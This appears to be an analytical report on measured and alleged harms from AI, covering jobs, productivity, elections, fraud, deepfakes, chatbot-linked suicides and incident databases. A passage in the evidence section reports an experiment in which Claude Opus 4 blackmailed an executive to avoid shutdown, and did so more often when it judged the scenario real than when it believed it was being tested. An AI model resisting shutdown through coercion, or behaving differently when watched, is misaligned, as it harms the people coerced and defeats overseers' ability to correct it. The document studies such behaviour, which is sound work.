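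Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) covers the central bank's figures, including a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations. The title translates as "Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI", but the study did not find this. A fall in hiring can do lasting damage to the careers of first-time job seekers, but it is different from firms replacing existing staff.

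Mehdi and Frenette found in Statistics Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey that employment in Canada grew by about 5% among people aged 15 to 29 between November 2022 and December 2025, compared with 10% among people aged 30 to 49. Young people did worse both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not, with no significant difference between the two kinds of job. Another Statistics Canada study also found little sign that AI was responsible, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

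Other Canadian evidence supports both sides. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* reports that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers seldom hold the office jobs that chatbots affect most, so something else is probably hurting them. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people now have more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The rates at which people lost or left their jobs were almost the same. This comparison cannot show whether the gap widened before or after ChatGPT's release.

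Some of these differences come from what the researchers measured. Job-finding rates can change before employment does, because a fall in hiring takes time to reduce the number of people in work. Wide age bands can also hide an effect. If a quarter of workers aged 15 to 29 belonged to a group with a 19% shortfall and the others had none, the shortfall for the whole band would be less than 5%, which a household survey could easily miss. Statistics Canada's most exposed category is also broad, and includes both retail salespeople and software engineers. But ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a weaker pattern in national surveys, so 19% may be too high for the United States as a whole.

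The strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline among early-career workers comes from Denmark. According to Karger and colleagues, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a study of Danish workers and their employers, found a similar decline but no strong link between it and whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be largest at the firms that use it. AI could still be responsible if firms stopped hiring because they expected it to do the work later, or because they lost customers to rivals that use it, but these possibilities are not evidence that AI caused the decline.

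None of these studies finds economy-wide job losses. Their results differ on whether young people in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than other young people, and none establishes how much of any difference AI caused.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth vary even more than estimates of its effect on jobs. One of the lowest is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital) in the United States over ten years.

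Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Under the theorem, a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises productivity by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving. For example, if tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

To find the share, Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. To find the saving, he averaged the results of experiments in which AI helped people write documents and answer customers' questions, and got a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. The whole calculation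 is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

The gain is therefore about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% because he thought the experiments had tested unusually easy tasks. Since the inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the estimate.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
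| AI is profitable for 50% of affected tasks, not 23% | 1.4% |
| AI saves 50% of labour costs, not 27% | 1.2% |
| AI can affect 40% of tasks, not 19.9% | 1.3% |
| All three changes | 5.4% |

The 23% is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of when it would be profitable for firms to build computer vision systems to inspect things, but a firm that wants a chatbot to draft letters doesn't have to build anything. The experiments behind the 27% used systems from 2023 or earlier, which were much less capable than today's. So both inputs look too low, though nobody knows by how much. The method also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years.

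Karger and colleagues list several competing estimates of AI's effect on economic growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024) expect AI to add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, depending on how widely firms adopt it and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Making all three changes in the table gives about 0.5 points a year, the bottom of that range. At the high end, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour.

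National statistics will be slow to show whether forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth were accurate. If productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its ten-year average has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.3 points. An effect of 0.07 points would be undetectable, and even an effect of 0.5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

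### What economists expect, and output so far

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected US gross domestic product (GDP) to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run. The extra half point would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, though respondents did not necessarily attribute all of the extra growth to AI.

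The survey also asked for conditional forecasts. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year in this scenario, and the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Respondents attributed about half of this fall to AI, which amounts to around 10 million lost jobs.

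Earlier forecasts of capability were too slow, so a reader may reasonably give the rapid scenario more weight than the economists did. But even someone certain of it would raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point. Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so better benchmark scores alone would not resolve the dispute. Growth of 3.5% seems low if machines can do most work. The economists may be right that bottlenecks would limit growth, or they may be relying on precedents that would no longer apply.

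GDP growth so far is little help in judging forecasts of AI's effects. The US economy grew by 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024, so growth of 2.5% would not be unusual. Building data centres also adds to GDP, whether or not anyone uses them productively.

Firms and workers can report effects that don't show up in national totals. Genre and Parpais (2026) describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, in which 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026. Only 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, far less than the savings in the experiments that Acemoglu used. Their output would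 rise by about 3% if they spent all the saved time on equally productive work.

### More code than software

If AI raises output anywhere, it should do so in programming, where people adopted it early and use it heavily. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone who correctly predicted a 180% increase in coding activity, and assumed that releases would grow at the same rate, would have overestimated the increase in releases sixfold.

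A bottleneck could produce this result. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the other 64% includes deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing what breaks. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, releases come out about 1.3 times as fast (1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8)). The 36% was chosen to fit the result, so this shows only that a bottleneck of plausible size is enough to explain it.

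Downloads are limited instead by people's time and need for new programs. They are also an imperfect measure of value, because programmers may have used AI to make existing products safer or faster, which might not attract more users, and a company's internal software has no public downloads.

### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It warned that AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. More than 60 countries held national elections that year. Later in January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

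Later reviews found fewer deepfakes than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI had changed the results. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases in a *Wired* database were not meant to deceive. Some politicians, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches.

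These counts miss fakes that circulated only in private messages and AI-written text that nobody recognised, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. Even a few fakes could matter if one came at the right moment. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost by about five points. Some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake, but nobody has shown how many voters changed their minds because of the recording.

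There are good reasons to think the effects were small. Misleading material was already easy to make, since anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph, so the risk AI added was limited. Voters are also hard to persuade. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. A fake video is one of many things voters see, and it often reaches people who already agree with it.

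Precautions may have helped too. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. Many of those requests were probably harmless, and some users may have gone to another image generator, so the number of refusals does not show how many deceptive images the policy prevented.

### Persuasion in experiments and in daily use

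Chatbots, unlike fake videos, can answer a person's own objections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people, and the donations show that people acted on what they heard.

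In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

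The two studies are compatible. A debater in an experiment has the listener's attention, as did the chatbot that argued openly. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up while people were using it for other things, so its small effect doesn't show that AI argues badly. The result does give some reason to doubt that a company could quietly shift its users' politics a long way in a few weeks, but the experiment covered only one policy and did not measure the effects of years of use.

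A campaign could try to start open conversations between voters and its chatbot. If it reached 5% of voters and moved each by 21 points, average opinion would shift by about one point, which could matter in a close election if it carried over to votes. This assumes that the effect lasts until polling day and that ordinary voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot as readily as paid participants do. The campaign's opponents could also use chatbots.

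### Delay, mitigation, poor measurement or a real limit?

Part of the pattern may come from which forecasts people remember, since predictions of mass unemployment get more attention than predictions of 2.5% growth. Some forecasts are also too recent to score. These points don't explain the whole pattern, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected while the measured effects on jobs and output remain modest.

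The effects may be late, as they were with electric motors. If so, they should grow with the time since a firm adopted AI, and appear first in firms that have reorganised their work. The widening gap among young American workers fits this explanation, but it also fits a worsening market for graduates. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to link several years of payroll records to data on when each firm adopted AI and which tasks it handed over. If adoption causes the gap, firms that started in 2023 should generally show larger changes than similar firms that started in 2025.

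If mitigation is the reason deepfakes had so little effect in 2024, their effects should be larger in places without it. Researchers could test this by comparing elections before and after a company changes its rules on political images. They could also follow users whose requests a chatbot refuses and check whether they get what they wanted elsewhere. If most of them do, refusals cannot explain the small effect in 2024.

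If poor measurement explains the missing effects, some have already happened unrecorded, and better data on past years would reveal them. Such data would not reveal effects that are only delayed. For elections, volunteers could share their private messages with researchers. For software, companies could report faults and running costs as well as releases. GDP also leaves out much of the value people get from free chatbots, so some of the missing benefit may never appear in it.

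If AI's effects had a real limit, they would stay small even among the heaviest users, long after adoption and as the systems improved. Researchers could test for such a limit by repeating Velez and colleagues' experiment with more capable models and over longer periods. If covert persuasion still moved opinion by about a point, the likely constraint would be people's attention. In software, the equivalent test is whether releases and downloads stay flat once AI also does the checking and planning.

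The reason AI's effects have been small so far probably differs by subject. Campaigns struggled to change votes long before chatbots existed, so a limit on how much voters can be persuaded is a good explanation for AI's small effects on the 2024 elections. A similar limit is a weaker explanation for jobs, because firms have had less than four years to reorganise and the gap among young workers was still widening in June 2026.

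## Which harms from AI have been observed, and how well are they measured?

Most recorded harms from AI have fallen on particular people, such as a mother who paid a fake kidnapper or a girl whose classmates made pornographic images of her, rather than on a whole society, as mass unemployment or a stolen election would. Some harms are only alleged, for example in a lawsuit. Others are established, because a court, an investigation or an admission has confirmed what happened and that AI contributed. Far fewer are measured, meaning someone has estimated how many people suffered the harm and how many would have suffered it without AI.

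### Biased decisions

One of the best-measured cases of discrimination by an automated system comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that a large hospital used to choose patients for extra care. They compared the software's risk scores for nearly 50,000 patients with their medical records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

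The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input, but hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

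The study measured who was selected but did not follow patients to see whether their health suffered. It also could not show that staff would have chosen more fairly without the software.

Most other cases lack numbers like these. Amazon reportedly built a recruiting tool between 2014 and 2017 and trained it on résumés mostly from men. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* lists the tool's gender bias as an allegation, and nobody has published a count of women who were denied a job because of it. The same database includes cases in which US police allegedly arrested people after a false face-recognition match. Police forces rarely publish how many face-recognition searches they run, so the share that end in a wrongful arrest is unknown.

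### How much fraud is due to AI?

In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent fraudsters $25.6 million after a video call on which the other participants were AI-generated fakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites this as one of several high-profile harms. The case shows that AI can make a very large fraud possible, but we can't estimate from one case how common such frauds are.

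The best figures on scale come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complainants reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, including $17.7 billion from fraud. For the first time, the report also gives figures for AI-related complaints. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

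SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum. The FBI said the figure could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and many victims cannot tell whether a message or voice came from AI. But the figure may also include fraud that didn't use AI, because iTnews describes these complaints as ones that referenced AI. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the fraudsters used none.

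Even if every case were labeled correctly, we would not know the marginal risk, which is the fraud that AI added. If half of the $893 million would have been lost anyway, because a script and a stolen photograph would have worked as well, then AI added about $450 million. If fraudsters also used AI, unnoticed, to obtain a fifth of the other losses, and could not have obtained a quarter of that money without it, then AI added another $1 billion. The total would be about $1.4 billion, or 7% of all losses. Nobody has good estimates of these fractions, and other plausible values would give a much lower or higher total.

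The trend in reported fraud losses is a rough check on claims that AI is driving fraud. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, and then took three more years to double. Between 2024 and 2025 they rose by about $4.3 billion. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase. The growth of fraud is therefore weak evidence that AI's contribution is large, although it could still be large, since losses might have levelled off without AI.

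AI fraud also does not seem to target older people more than other internet crime does. According to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%. In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over accounted for about 37% of all losses.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports much larger estimates from the Consumer Federation of America, which put the true cost of online crime at $148.2 billion and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud report it as often as victims of other online crime do. Many victims certainly don't report the crime, but the $6.3 billion estimate is not independent evidence about AI-enabled fraud.

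### Non-consensual sexual images

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. Courts and police have established many individual cases. In September 2026, for example, New York authorities shut down 12 websites with fake pornography of about 1,200 people, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

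Surveys can reach victims who never contact the police. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 6% said that someone had made a fake nude image of them. If that share held for the whole age group, about two million people would be victims. The true share could be lower if victims were more likely to answer the survey, or higher because some victims never learn that an image exists.

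The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images on the social network X in 11 days around the start of 2026. It based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced there. The group didn't look at users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

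The marginal risk from AI is easier to see with fake nudes than with fraud. People could make fake nudes with photo-editing software long before 2022, but making convincing ones took skill and time. AI tools let a schoolchild do it in seconds, so AI has probably caused much of this harm, though nobody knows the total.

### Errors in professional work

Invented precedents in court filings are easy to confirm because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases cited. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 19 records of errors in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal documents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists among them a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, a KPMG report with allegedly invented citations and a South African government white paper. Judges penalised the lawyers in several of the legal cases.

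The damage is usually small, but in one recorded case an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that did not exist, so the error may have affected a ruling.

This evidence is limited because it comes from settings where somebody checks for errors. Opponents can look up the citations in a court filing, but an AI-written summary of a patient's history or an insurance claim has no citations to look up. The published cases do not show whether errors in such summaries are rarer or more common than in court filings. They also do not give an error rate for court filings, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors.

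### Harm to chatbot users

The most serious allegations concern people who died or hurt others after long conversations with a chatbot. For example, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers*. Other records describe delusions that chatbots allegedly encouraged and attacks they allegedly helped plan.

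US states have now taken up such claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

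These claims remain allegations until a court rules on them or OpenAI admits them. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote, and some of its messages may be indefensible whatever happened next, but the records can't show what the person would have done without ChatGPT. The lawsuits may not settle that question, because a court could find that OpenAI misled the public about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

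### Does ChatGPT raise or lower the risk of suicide?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

That number is alarming on its own, but many people consider suicide without ever using a chatbot. In the US government's *National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. That is a yearly rate and OpenAI's is a weekly one, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long people stay at risk. If each person who made a plan was at risk for one week of the year, the weekly rate would be 1.4% / 52, or 0.027%, far below OpenAI's figure. If each was at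 risk for between five and six weeks, it would be about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's.

Other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers. Distress may lead some people to use a chatbot, while others in distress never mention it to one. Detection errors also matter a great deal because the signs are so rare. Suppose the true share is 0.05%, and OpenAI's method catches all of these people but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. The measured share would then be 0.15%, and two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

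The figure therefore does not show that ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people, and it does not measure ChatGPT's effect on them. The lawsuits do not measure that effect either. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it. A few dozen known cases cannot show whether the true number is higher or lower than 72,000.

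To find out whether chatbot conversations affect self-harm, researchers would need to know what happened to people after their conversations, and to similar people who had different conversations or none. OpenAI could supply part of this evidence when it changes its safeguards. It reported that a new model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. If it gave such an update to a random half of its users first, researchers could compare later hospital visits for self-harm between the two halves, using data from users who consented to share their health records.

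Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of the people whom OpenAI flags attempt suicide within six months, and the better model reduces that by a tenth. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers would expect 100 attempts in one and 90 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 in each, they would expect 1,000 and 900, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The study would still only compare two versions of ChatGPT. Comparing ChatGPT with no chatbot would require another experiment, perhaps one that offered free access to randomly chosen people who didn't already use it.

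The average could also combine opposite effects on different people. A chatbot might persuade many people to call a friend or a doctor but encourage a few to harm themselves, and a fall in total deaths would not justify the conversations that did harm.

### How three databases count incidents

Researchers, journalists and governments often cite three collections of incidents.

| Collection | What it includes | Latest total |
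|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses that involve AI | Incident numbers reached 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News of actual harms, and of events that could plausibly lead to harm | About 17,600 in mid-September 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Records from the AI Incident Database, sorted by risk, cause and severity | 1,600 |

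*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's rules. An event qualifies if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. Near misses count only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. If a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice, that is a near miss, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down is not. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applies a stricter test that requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database, some of its incidents fail that test.

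The OECD's much larger total comes mainly from a different method. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort world news about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. The monitor classes many warnings as hazards. Its entries for September 2026 include a speech by a UN official and a study that likened language models to a "cognitive virus". Two entries dated 12 September appear to describe the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. The total also varies, since the OECD has shown another figure of about 17,000, and neither figure counts only actual harms.

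According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and nobody has yet completed a systematic check of the accuracy of the classifications. Because it relies on that database, the tracker is not a third count and has all the database's gaps, but it can help people explore the reports.

### Why a rising count may not mean more harm

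Booth (2026) reports in TIME, using figures from the AI Incident Database, that incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 brought more than all of 2024. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of harms is recorded. If use doubled, harm per use fell by a third and the share recorded rose by half, the count would double (2 × 2/3 × 1.5), but total harm would rise by only a third.

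Changes in what editors look for can have a large effect on how many records the database adds. According to Atherton, it added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton noticed election fakes there and looked for earlier cases. Those 15 records are more than a third of the increase of 40. The May to July batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023.

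Late additions like these also change the totals for past years. TechRound (2026) gives 346 incidents for 2025, while Globaia gives 362, which it attributes to the Stanford AI Index. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps revising its figures for earlier years. The count for a recent year may therefore be too low until the editors add the remaining incidents.

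The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful correction to headlines about soaring incident counts, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer. If newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share about harm will fall even if just as many people are hurt.

Incidents also vary enormously in size, but each counts as one. In one record, a couple in Florida paid a fraudulent vet's bill after receiving an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. In another, listed by the AI Incident Database, a Taiwanese romance scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of $28 million.

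Robotaxis show that measuring harms relative to use can give a very different impression from counting incidents. At least six of the records from May to July concern Waymo, a robotaxi company, including one about a car that allegedly blocked an ambulance. Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the estimate is imprecise because serious crashes were rare. But it compares the cars' safety with that of human drivers, which can't be done from a list of crashes alone.

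### Harms that never reach the news

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to 2,000 of 100,000 applicants. Most of those refused assume that their income was too low. They can't see the other applications, so they have nothing to report to a journalist. A database built from press reports would record no incident, or a single one if a regulator later investigated. The hospital software was similar, since no patient could have noticed that a healthier person had taken their place.

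Fake videos of politicians are made to be seen, so journalists notice them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents. Misuse of these systems may have surged, but the share also reflects how easily people notice and report it. Atherton and McGregor warn that the incident database probably overrepresents rich countries, famous companies and English-language news, and underrepresents harms that occur inside private organisations or through ordinary administration.

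Finding less visible harms, such as discrimination in lending, requires records that the public rarely sees. A regulator could compare how well borrowers from different groups repay their loans, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex.

### Which harms are well measured?

Very few harms from AI are well measured. Robotaxi crashes are the best measured, because researchers know both the number of crashes and the distance driven, and can compare the crash rate with that of human drivers. Bias in some individual systems is also well measured, but only where researchers gained access to the data. Fraud is only partly measured, because the FBI has a reasonable count of the losses people report but a much less reliable count of those that involved AI.

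AI-generated sexual images, invented citations, and frauds in which AI imitates a real person are all well documented. AI's role is clear in many cases, but the total number of cases is uncertain. The evidence that chatbots have contributed to deaths is weaker. The conversations are often on record, but their effect on the user is usually still disputed, and no one has measured the effect across all users.

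Biased decisions about loans, jobs and benefits are probably the most undercounted, because the people they harm seldom find out. Sexual images of private individuals and frauds that embarrass their victims are probably undercounted too, since many victims who know about the harm choose not to report it. Errors in documents that nobody checks may also be undercounted. It is less clear how far the counts fall short, so a harm with a low count could be small or large.

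## How does a speculative harm become an observed one?

Some recorded harms were predicted before they occurred. In 2018 researchers warned that AI would help people carry out cyberattacks, and by the end of 2025 both criminals and a state-backed group had reportedly used it that way. Other predicted harms have been observed only in the laboratory, and at least one that an AI developer took seriously did not occur when people feared it would. Evidence about a predicted harm usually builds up gradually, so people can revise their estimates before anyone has counted the victims.

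### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is a theoretical argument for how the harm could happen. People can make one before the technology exists, and it may be right decades early. It may also rest on steps that are each plausible but unlikely to all occur. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum standard for claims that AI raises biological risk: a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account.

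A laboratory demonstration shows that an AI system can behave in the predicted way, but it can exaggerate the danger because researchers often design the setting to bring that behaviour out. In a 2025 experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often AI would blackmail someone in a real office.

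A test under conditions closer to actual use, such as one that gives people real laboratory equipment, helps to show whether the harm would occur despite ordinary obstacles. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

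A single case outside the laboratory shows that all the obstacles to a harm can fail, but it may have depended on unusual circumstances and might never recur. Harm measured at scale is the strongest evidence, though even a careful count can be too low if many victims never report what happened.

The risks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in February 2026 had reached very different points.

| Risk | What they found | Strongest evidence |
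|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and sexual images | Many documented cases, little systematic data on how common or severe they are | Repeated events |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated attackers actively use AI | Repeated events |
| Manipulation | AI can match human writers in experiments; real use exists but is not widespread | Experiments and some events |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices | Laboratory tests |
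| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas | Argument and laboratory tests |

### How far should each grade move an estimate?

Evidence should change an estimate according to how much likelier it was to appear if the harm is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the harm is coming / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

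Suppose someone thinks a predicted harm has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, of becoming serious within ten years. The chances in this table are invented to show the method, and each row starts again from 10%.

| Evidence | Chance if the harm is coming | Chance if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in an artificial demonstration | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Success in a realistic test | 60% | 20% | 25% |
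| An isolated event | 50% | 10% | 36% |

The artificial demonstration barely changes the estimate because researchers could probably have produced it whether or not the hypothesis is true. The realistic test is more informative because it can easily fail. The chance of failure is 40% if the hypothesis is true and 80% if it is false, so a failure lowers the estimate to about 5%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a success has to lower it after a failure.

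A theoretical argument helps set the starting 10%, so hearing it again shouldn't change the estimate. A measured harm at scale leaves no doubt that the harm occurs, so the remaining uncertainty is about its size and future growth. Someone who sees all three kinds of evidence in the table shouldn't just multiply the ratios together, because the results aren't independent. For instance, a real event is less surprising after a success in a realistic test.

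### Cyberattacks

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 26 researchers predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more common. There was little sign of this for several years. In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts it linked to five state-affiliated groups, but said its models gave them only limited, incremental help. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report still treated the risk as largely hypothetical.

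Test results were changing faster. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models for the British government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rising from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks that typically require ten years' experience. These results justified a moderate increase in concern, since they showed growing ability but not that attackers would use it.

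Reports of real attacks followed. In August 2025 Anthropic said that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. It said the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical details that others could use to check this account. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore uncertain, but the two reports were good reason to become much more confident that attackers would use AI.

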